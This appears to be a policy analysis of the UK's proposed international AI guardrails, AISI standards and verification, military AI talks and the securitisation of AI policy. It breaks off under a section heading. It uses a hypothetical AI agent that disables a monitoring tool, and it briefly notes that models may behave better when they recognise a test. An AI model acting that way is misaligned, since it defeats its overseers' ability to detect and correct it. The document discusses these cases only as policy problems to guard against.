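To see what each guardrail might mean in practice, suppose a company uses AI agents to write and test code for its next model, and one agent switches off a monitoring tool because the tool is slowing it down.

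**Control.** Burnham wants AI to do what people want, and wants people to be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The company would need to record what its agents do, notice that the monitor had stopped and be able to halt the work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the ability to tell what a system is doing "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published two days after Burnham's statement, explains that overseers may need to detect honest mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

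Taken literally, this guardrail would require a guarantee that no developer can yet give. AISI's directors told Burnham that there is no known way to make a model always behave as intended. A realistic version would set a minimum level of monitoring and require companies to stop work if they fell below it. Burnham has not proposed such a level.

**Openness about risk.** Developers would have to tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. In the example, the company would report the disabled monitor even if nobody had been hurt. Governments would need someone able to receive the report, understand it and protect any sensitive details.

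Burnham did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The 24-hour deadline in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a possible model, but a cyber attack is easier to recognise than an AI agent behaving oddly. Governments would also have to decide how much to publish. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its monitor could help other developers prevent the problem but could also help someone trying to cause it. American companies may be unwilling to send incident reports to a body that shares them with China.

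**Independent checking.** Burnham's wording is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". In the example, outside experts would need the agents' logs as well as the finished model, because testing the model after release might not reveal what happened during development. Governments would have to create or approve bodies to do this work, and agree when to accept each other's findings.

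The word "can" leaves open whether experts would have a right to check or would need the company's permission. Burnham also did not say who would choose and pay them. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in company accounting.

**Public benefit.** The public should be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", that developers build it for science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Keeping it from bad actors could become a fairly specific duty for companies to test their safeguards against misuse, check who is buying access to dangerous abilities and protect their models from theft.

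The rest is much harder to turn into an obligation. A government can pay for medical research that uses AI, but it is unclear what a developer would have to do to comply, or how anyone would measure the result. Public confidence is also a poor measure of benefit, because people can be confident in a harmful product. G20 governments are unlikely to agree on who counts as a bad actor when some of them accuse each other of cyber attacks.

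### Have the promised standards appeared?

AISI is supposed to provide the technical detail. Burnham promised that it would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. A technical standard describes how to do something in enough detail for someone else to check that it was done. For the control guardrail, for example, a standard could specify which actions by AI agents a company must record and how long it must keep the records.

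AISI does not appear to have published the promised document by early December, but it has published two related texts. The monitorability primer introduces the subject but sets no standard. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12 October, a few hours after Narayan's speech, gives AISI's view of the practices that developers most urgently need. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models.

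AISI argued in the October paper that AI's progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. This matters for the compact because most of AISI's own work has been testing models shortly before release, which would be too late for a danger that arises inside the company months earlier.

In the paper, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to help companies establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards. Governments could then refer to those standards in an agreement or a law. This is a normal way to develop technical rules, and starting with engineers should make the rules more workable. But the process is slow, and may not produce rules in time if the tipping point is close, as Burnham warned it may be.

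### How could anyone check a developer's claims?

A standard is of limited use if nobody can tell whether a company follows it. Verification, which means checking claims about how a system was built and tested, involves several separate problems.

The easiest check is to confirm that a company has released the same model it sent for testing. A computer can turn a model's files into a short code that changes if the files change. A tester can compare the code of the tested model with that of the released version, provided the company gives access to both. This does not cover changes outside the files, such as new instructions or tools, so the tester would have to check those separately.

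Test results are harder to verify. An independent tester can repeat the test but may get a different score with other settings, which is why the network of institutes has worked on common methods. The tester also needs to know whether the company trained the model on the questions. Verification is harder still when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

Claims about how a company trained a model are the hardest to check. Inspectors could examine its logs, interview staff and compare the computing power it says it used with the number of chips it owns and the electricity they consumed. They could also repeat a small part of the training to see whether the result matched the company's records. Because all of this exposes valuable secrets, a company might let inspectors run agreed checks on its premises without copying anything.

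None of these methods finds a model that a company or government keeps entirely hidden. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with undeclared sites, but a large nuclear plant is easier to recognise than a secret training run in a data centre that also does ordinary work. Burnham has not proposed a verification method. An agreement between the United States and China would probably depend on one, because neither country is likely to accept the other's word.

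### How clear is the proposal?

The table applies the four questions about practical clarity to each guardrail, as Burnham described them on 30 November.

| Guardrail | Who must act? | What risk triggers action? | Who checks? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Developers, by implication | AI "going wrong", not defined | Independent experts, not named | People "step in"; no penalty |
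| Openness about risk | Developers | Known risks and incidents, not defined | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independent checking | Developers and outside experts | Not specified | Independent experts, not named | Not specified |
| Public benefit | Not specified | Use by "bad actors", not defined | Not specified | Not specified |

The proposal is clearer than the Paris statement about who has to act, and it includes outside checks, which the Paris statement did not. But it sets no level of risk at which a developer would have to act, although ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 planned to work on this, and it sets no consequences for failure. These gaps leave it open to the objection the UK made to the Paris statement in February 2025, that it lacked practical clarity.

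That is a harsh test for an opening proposal with a year of negotiation ahead. A short list of principles also gives other governments room to contribute, and a detailed British draft might have put them off. AISI's standards could fill some of the gaps, but only governments can agree penalties.

### Can the UK get the United States and China to agree?

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argued that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. An agreement without those two countries would leave out most frontier developers, the companies it was meant to cover.

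The American government is wary of any measure that could make its companies lose ground to Chinese rivals, Hits Radio reported. It refused to sign at the Paris summit but accepted the explicitly voluntary text in New Delhi, which suggests it might accept another voluntary agreement. AISI has said it does not want to mandate requirements, which fits this preference well. The UK could probably win American support for a voluntary compact, but would have to give up most of what would make it enforceable.

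China may be more willing to sign an agreement than to comply with it. It endorsed the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' more detailed statement on severe risks in Seoul. The control guardrail is the most promising one to discuss with China, since the Chinese government does not want to lose control of its own AI systems. Independent checking would be much more sensitive, especially if the experts came from AISI, which works closely with British intelligence and American companies.

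Open-weight models pose a separate problem whichever countries sign, because their developers can't step in when something goes wrong and may never hear about an incident. The guardrails would have to apply before these models are published, so the compact would need a rule on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish. That rule would particularly affect Chinese companies, which make the strongest open-weight models. Narayan said Britain needs an international agreement because of open distribution, but Burnham's guardrails do not mention it.

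### Does everyone in the G20 have to agree?

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it doesn't vote. Leaders normally agree their declaration by consensus, so one determined member can block or weaken a sentence. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda and runs the negotiations, but it can't impose a result.

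The G20 has agreed on AI before. In 2019 its leaders, including those of the United States and China, endorsed non-binding principles on transparency, safety and accountability. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, studied nine years of G20 documents and found that the group's approach to AI stayed cooperative from one presidency to the next. He argued that the group had kept AI governance away from great-power rivalry by working sector by sector. This is only partly encouraging for the UK, because the compact would deal directly with the most powerful models, where the rivalry is strongest.

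A presidency can also issue a leaders' declaration without full agreement. South Africa did so in Johannesburg in November 2025, even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text. The UK would find this much harder on AI, because it needs American cooperation to test American models.

A smaller group could also go further than the rest. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, called Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing". It listed difficulties including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and very tight deadlines. The UK did something similar at Bletchley, agreeing a general declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union, and a more specific plan on testing with a smaller group.

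The UK's obvious partners are middle powers, which have some influence but far less than the United States or China. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do it. The UK has started with Canada, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

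Such partnerships cannot by themselves compel an American or Chinese company to act. Their best leverage is their combined market. British ministers fear that a developer might skip the UK if it alone required independent testing, but the developer would lose far more business by skipping Britain, Canada, Japan, Germany and the rest of the EU together. The October and December articles therefore suggest two stages of one plan, in which the UK builds a group of middle powers and then uses the group's combined weight in talks with Washington and Beijing. The government has not said that this is its plan, and some of those countries may prefer the more demanding Norwegian and Finnish proposal.

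### Does AISI need legal powers?

The UK's strongest argument for leading these talks is AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it highly effective and note that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Ten other countries now have similar bodies, some of which had British help. But they also warn that AISI's way of working "has been under threat", because it depends on access to unreleased models and has no legal power to require that access. They think AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies.

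The British proposal would be more credible if the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a legal right of access to models. The UK is asking other governments to accept independent checks on developers, but AISI can examine a model only if the company agrees, and a company could withdraw its cooperation just when it had something to hide. With a right of access, AISI could also show other countries how compulsory checks work and what they cost.

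The government mainly worries that companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Engineers may also speak more freely to researchers who want to help fix a problem than to inspectors who can punish them, and AISI has learned a lot through such informal contact. Parliament could address this by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving AISI as its technical adviser, much as accident investigators work separately from the bodies that enforce safety law. Officials fear that AISI would lose its early access to models even under this arrangement.

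Burnham has increased AISI's resources but not its powers. His government's Budget provided another £500 million for work that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money should allow AISI to test more models and help more countries, but it doesn't give AISI the right to see a model that a company doesn't want to share.

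## How does the UK treat military and intelligence uses of AI in international talks?

The Manchester Compact is about what AI developers do. The AI summits have covered only civil uses of AI, as the Paris signatories pointed out in a note to their statement, so governments discuss their armed forces' use of it elsewhere. The UK takes part in a separate series of summits on military AI, in debates at the UN General Assembly, and in long-running talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. There is no comparable forum for intelligence agencies' use of AI, which comes up mainly when treaty drafters exclude it.

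### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The UK co-hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024 with South Korea, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. Sixty-three countries adopted the second summit's "Blueprint for Action", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. China attended but did not adopt it.

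The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its main text on the day. The list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45, including the UK but not the United States or China. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that at least one of those two powers had backed each earlier REAIM text.

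In the A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action*, REAIM (2026) invited governments to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, test each system for its intended uses, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. Under the text, states and individuals remain responsible for decisions, and AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement. The listed risks include loss of control and AI advancing faster than the methods for checking it. Nine months later, AISI's directors gave Burnham a similar warning about AI in general.

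Much of this resembles Burnham's guardrails, but it lacks their independent checks. The signatories encourage governments to share information about their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", so each government decides what to disclose. The same condition applies to visits to one another's facilities.

The UK also endorsed an American text from 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, under which military AI must comply with international law and operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Just over 50 states have endorsed it, according to *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Like the REAIM texts, it is non-binding.

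At the UN, the UK convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in 2023. In December 2025 it co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the next edition of the SIPRI chapter, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) saw the resolution as a possible step towards a dedicated UN process on military AI, though it arranged only three days of informal talks in Geneva.

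The UK therefore took a different position from the Trump administration on military AI twice in about two months, at the UN and in A Coruña. This is further evidence that it does not simply follow the US in AI diplomacy. But neither text obliged the UK to change how its forces use AI, so it gave up little by disagreeing.

### Why does the UK prefer existing law to a new weapons treaty?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The term can cover both a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship and a drone that searches a town for people carrying rifles. Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980s treaty whose members decide by consensus.

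Many states favour a two-tier agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, and restrict the rest. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. These rules apply to all weapons, so the main disagreement is whether autonomous weapons need additional ones.

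In February 2023 Alex Chalk, then a defence minister, told Parliament that international law and existing regulatory frameworks "are appropriate to new weapons systems and capabilities" (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2023)). The next month the UK joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which proposed prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law.

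In 2024, New Zealand, Pakistan and others proposed that armies use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and only against objects, not people. The International Committee of the Red Cross agreed. Palayer and Bruun reported that the UK, Germany and Israel opposed such categorical limits, arguing that whether an attack is lawful depends on the context.

The British argument has some force, because a ban on targeting people would rule out an autonomous gun that fired on soldiers crossing an empty stretch of desert, even though a human gunner could lawfully shoot at them. Supporters of a ban can reply that the gun may not detect that one of the soldiers is surrendering, and it is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering. A fixed rule is also easier to apply in advance than a judgement about how well software will perform on a battlefield.

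Unlike the summit declarations, humanitarian law is binding. A state can be held responsible for violations, and courts can try individuals for war crimes. But each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, usually in private, and the law doesn't specify how much control a person must have over an attack. For example, an officer who approves a target every few seconds on a computer's advice is formally in charge but may exercise little judgement.

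Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think existing law implicitly requires human control. The United States regards human control as a useful way to comply with the law, but not as a legal duty. Most states now accept the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues. This phrase is close to the UK's policy commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" (Parallel Parliament).

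The UK has not always tried to narrow the talks. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. The UK joined New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and others in objecting that the word "identify" could exclude too many systems.

### Has the British position on a treaty changed?

In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to start negotiating from the experts' draft. They included France, Germany, Italy and Norway, but not the UK or any of its five partners from 2023. The group left open whether the result should be legally binding, so a country could have joined without accepting a treaty.

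The UK was more supportive at the General Assembly that December. A resolution on autonomous weapons urged the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and 164 states voted for it. The UK presumably voted in favour, since it was not among the six states that opposed the resolution, which included the United States, or the seven that abstained.

By September 2026, support for negotiating on the experts' text had grown further, to 76 states, including a majority of the convention's members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the pro-treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, ranked the UK among the more active speakers in that year's talks.

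The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Early in the week, most supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the two countries then gradually weakened the text. "Protocol" became "instrument", and at about 3:30 on the last morning "negotiate" became "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word. The text also lost a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributed the weaker agreement to big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

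Løvold did not record what the UK did. The final mandate, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", fits the UK's long-standing position well because it allows talks to continue without committing anyone to new law, but this doesn't show the UK asked for the weaker wording. The UK's preference for existing law is well documented up to 2024, but its position on the 2028 plan is unclear.

### What does British defence policy allow?

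The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022, with the policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry did not rule out putting AI in weapons. It also said that real-time human supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance", which the Bishop of Oxford questioned in Parliament (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons*, 2022). Missile defence is the obvious example, because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

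Ministers have repeatedly said that the UK has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. They promise human involvement "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". That wording would allow people to exercise much of their influence while designing and testing a weapon, without someone approving each shot.

The promise about fully autonomous weapons is hard to check without a definition of "fully". In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons, and saw "no good reason" why the UK could not do what other states had done (UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*). The campaign group Article 36 also wanted the government to explain where it saw "the lines of acceptability" (Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*). Both wanted clarity about how general principles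 would work in practice, which is roughly what the UK later found missing in the Paris statement.

The Lords committee also wanted the UK to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The UK had already joined France and the United States in 2022 in promising to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. That promise still allows AI to help with less critical work.

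The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 gave autonomy a larger role in British military plans. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told MPs that the UK would use "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. For example, a ship or satellite might detect a target, software might help identify it, and a drone might attack it.

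These plans give the UK a reason to resist detailed limits, particularly limits that Russia might ignore. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister described this as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn. Every country might be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. The minister still thought the speed of military AI made work on responsible use more urgent.

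### Did the UK sign the Paris text on weapons?

On 11 February 2025, the day the UK refused to sign the main Paris statement, a smaller group of countries issued a declaration on keeping human control of AI-enabled weapons. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, reports 26 signatories, most of them European.

The UK does not appear to have signed the military text. The most direct evidence is the website report that neither the UK nor the United States signed it. Twycross's July 2025 letter on the refusal gives some indirect support, because it mentioned British signatures on sustainability and cyber security but none on weapons. No minister seems to have explained the decision.

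The text would have required little of the UK. Its signatories promised never to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" makes this much narrower than a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which is how left-wing members of France's Assemblée nationale described it. A weapon that attacks without approval for each target could still comply if a commander had set limits on where and when it operated. British ministers had already said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons, so the promise alone does not easily explain why the UK refused to sign. Ministers may have preferred to keep discussion of the subject in Geneva.

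The table compares the British and American records.

| Text or vote | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Endorsed | Led |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed, co-hosted the summit | Endorsed |
| Paris declaration on weapons, February 2025 | Apparently did not sign | Did not sign |
| Joint call for weapons negotiations, September 2025 | Did not join | Did not join |
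| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Co-sponsored | Voted against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Presumably in favour | Voted against |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

### What does the Council of Europe convention exempt?

The UK has signed only one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, from September 2024. It requires governments to make sure AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights. Governments must also assess risks, provide oversight and report to the other parties on what they have done. They may either apply the treaty's duties directly to other private companies or deal with the risks in another way.

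The treaty does not cover defence. A government also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

For example, if a council used AI to decide who receives housing support, the AI treaty would apply. If MI5 used AI to pick out suspects from phone records, the UK could exempt that use from the treaty, though MI5 would still have to respect the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the Royal Air Force used AI to choose targets, humanitarian law would apply instead of the AI treaty.

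The Council of Europe's AI treaty could hardly have covered national defence, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work, so the omission of defence need not reflect a British wish for secrecy. The treaty's national security exemption was more of a choice. Every party can use it, but a government could decide not to.

The treaty does not yet fully bind the UK, which has not ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2025). A British ratification would count towards those three, but the European Union's does not. Canada and Japan, two of the UK's close partners, signed the binding treaty on 11 February 2025, the day the UK rejected the non-binding Paris statement.

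### Does the UK apply a double standard?

In Paris the UK complained that other governments had avoided hard questions about national security. But it often treats national security as a reason to disclose less about its own use of AI, or to leave the subject out. It wants outside experts to check AI companies but has not accepted such checks on its armed forces. In 2023 the Lords committee suggested a more consistent approach, urging the government to apply the Bletchley Declaration's principles of human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI to defence.

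One reply is that it makes sense to seek new commitments where there is less law. British forces already have binding duties under humanitarian law, while developers of frontier AI face few specific rules in most countries. This reply is stronger for weapons than for intelligence, because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and has little bearing on peacetime spying or hacking. For intelligence, the UK relies on human rights law and its own legislation.

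Verification is also harder for weapons than for commercial AI models. Satellites can count tanks, but they can't show whether a weapon is autonomous, because autonomy is mostly software. A drone that needs a human operator today might work alone after an update and look the same. Inspectors would need its code and records to check, and those could show an enemy how to defeat it. A company that sells access to a model already lets outsiders use it, so testers can learn a lot without seeing anything so sensitive.

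Checking military AI would expose secrets, but checking how a company trains a model would also expose valuable ones, and the UK still wants independent experts to check developers. Some independent oversight is possible even when the work is secret. Judges already see secret material when they review warrants for the intelligence agencies' most intrusive surveillance. The UK could give a security-cleared British body a similar role in checking military AI, without giving Russian or Chinese inspectors access.

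The charge is also too strong if it means that the UK refuses all limits on itself, because the UK has endorsed political commitments on military AI even when the United States would not. In both civil and military AI, it usually prefers flexible commitments to new binding rules. The clearest inconsistency is that the UK asks companies to accept outside scrutiny but leaves armed forces to assess themselves.

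That gap matters most for loss of control. A system that escapes its operators is dangerous whether a company or an army built it, and both may use the same commercial model. The Manchester Compact could reduce the risk for military customers too if it covers how developers build and test their models. But if the compact, like the summits, covers only civil AI, a government could train a frontier model for its own forces without any of Burnham's guardrails. He has not said which he intends, although AISI already works with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

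## Does a focus on security push out ethics and inclusion?

Governments cite national security to keep their armed forces and intelligence agencies out of most AI agreements. Treating AI as a security matter can also affect civil policy, because it influences which harms ministers discuss, which research they fund and who may see the results. Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a security matter securitisation. In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that this happens when someone in authority persuades an audience that the issue threatens the survival of something they value. The issue then moves out of ordinary politics, where people weigh trade-offs and compromise, and the government can take measures that the public would otherwise reject.

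For example, a prime minister might tell Parliament that hackers using AI could shut down the power grid for months. If MPs believe the warning, they may let the government censor research or take over data centres. The theory is about how the warning persuades people, and it applies whether or not the warning is true. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that a successful warning shows only that people found it convincing.

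By this definition, Britain has only partly securitised AI. Burnham has warned of a "dangerous tipping point", but he hasn't asked for emergency powers. AI companies still choose whether to share their models, and the government is putting its new cyber security rules through Parliament as an ordinary bill. The criticism that security pushes out ethics and inclusion is therefore mostly about priorities, money and access to information.

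### What studies of security language have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. In the threat version, a named enemy justifies urgent and exceptional action. In the risk version, officials manage a possible harm through precautions such as monitoring and safety margins.

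A 2019 report by the US National Security Commission on AI was a clear example of the threat version. It referred to China 696 times, and "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes assigned to its text, against 3.34% for "regulation". In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%. The two researchers concluded that the risk version makes lasting cooperation between countries easier. Their evidence is limited, since a commission on national security will naturally write about enemies, and counting words can't show that the language caused a policy.

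The distinction between a risk and a threat is still useful for the UK, which describes AI in both ways. AISI's tests and Burnham's guardrails treat AI as a risk to manage. The NCSC's statement that China is best placed to use AI against British infrastructure describes a threat from a particular enemy. Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, observed that AI and cyber security, once separate subjects, were increasingly merging in policy debate, with Britain as the main example.

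In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) asked whether governments mean the same thing by "safety". They measured which words tended to appear within 15 words of each other in policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. A pair scored 0 if the words appeared together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always appeared together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang argued that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to make reliable, and China as part of the social order. Governments can therefore agree on wording about AI safety while regulating different things.

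The scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted "robustness" in only 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches of American text, which is what a single use of the word would produce. The European result may come largely from a stock phrase in the EU's AI Act, "health, safety and fundamental rights". Guo and Zhang did not study the UK, but they note that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The distinction that British ministers drew when they renamed their institute would therefore be hard to express in a text that China also signs.

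### Why the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications" and leave out bias and freedom of speech. It would set up the criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

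Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He said the defence laboratory helped to assess models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning those that could serve medicine or weapons. He had told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes them openly. He also kept loss of control in its remit, warning that risks could come "from the models themselves". The renamed institute therefore covers more than "security" usually suggests.

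Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. This was a reasonable answer in 2025, because one institute can't study everything. But that department no longer exists, so the answer is out of date unless another part of government has taken on the work. Kyle also said the change matched public expectations of such an institute, but he cited no evidence for this.

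The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises large technology companies, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, focused on the defence partnership and did not mention bias. Khlaaf took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. Hackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models, and an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

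This complaint is that the new approach might deliver too little security. The government made the point about industry harder to dismiss by announcing a deal with Anthropic in the same press release. A separate government unit made that deal, which was about using AI in public services, but AISI depends on Anthropic for early access to its models. There is no public evidence that AISI has cleared a military system too early, though outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

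### Did the institute's work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in a written statement to Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The second claim is wrong about the institute's stated aims, because Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would study bias and misinformation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had also said that governments needed "sociotechnical" expertise, meaning an understanding of both how a technology works and how people and institutions use it.

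Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, thinks the change was substantial. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". Rachovitsa wrote that AISI and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks".

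AISI has not worked only on security since it was renamed. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, listed six areas of risk. Four were cyber misuse, science that could help build weapons, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The fifth, human influence, covers manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. The sixth, societal resilience, was new for 2025 and included jobs, overreliance on AI and the spread of AI-generated content. The table gives examples of work on society that AISI published or funded after the renaming.

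| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Grants to 20 outside projects | Protecting systems such as healthcare, transport and financial markets |
| September 2025 | Large study of people seeking political information | Whether chatbots inform or misinform voters |
| December 2025 | Large-scale experiments on persuasion | How conversational AI changes political opinions |
| February 2026 | Pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit | Whether AI makes workers more productive |
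| April 2026 | Research on sycophancy | How the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user |
| June 2026 | A test in five languages, in text and speech | Whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, used Isambard-AI, a national computing facility that the technology department helped to fund. In its Trends Report, AISI found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. AISI's interest in these social questions suggests that its concerns extend beyond espionage and hacking.

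Some of this work began before the renaming. The government first announced the grants programme at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* says each project could receive up to £200,000, so the 20 grants were worth at most £4 million in total. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million, including money from outside partners. AISI has kept its research on society, but on this evidence it puts much more money into controlling advanced systems.

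None of the titles on AISI's list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026 mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. Titles are a rough guide, since a study of something else may include a test for bias. These topics were also missing from the titles before the renaming, but their absence is consistent with Kyle's instruction. The later research is mostly about how AI affects people in general, for instance by misleading voters, and rarely about whether it treats some groups worse than others.

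AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, which introduces the Societal Resilience Team, is a partial exception. The team planned to study which groups are most at risk, and chose four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. Discrimination, such as an AI system wrongly refusing someone a loan because of their ethnicity, doesn't fit easily under any of the four. But the team also said it was interested in how schools, hospitals and the justice system use AI, which could lead it to study discrimination.

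The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's remit, though less than Rachovitsa suggests and more than Kyle admitted. Rachovitsa reported that the UK and the United States had also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but that the proposal had failed. The director of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A month after Rachovitsa's article appeared, however, the network's members adopted a name without the word "safety".

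### How security can crowd out other aims

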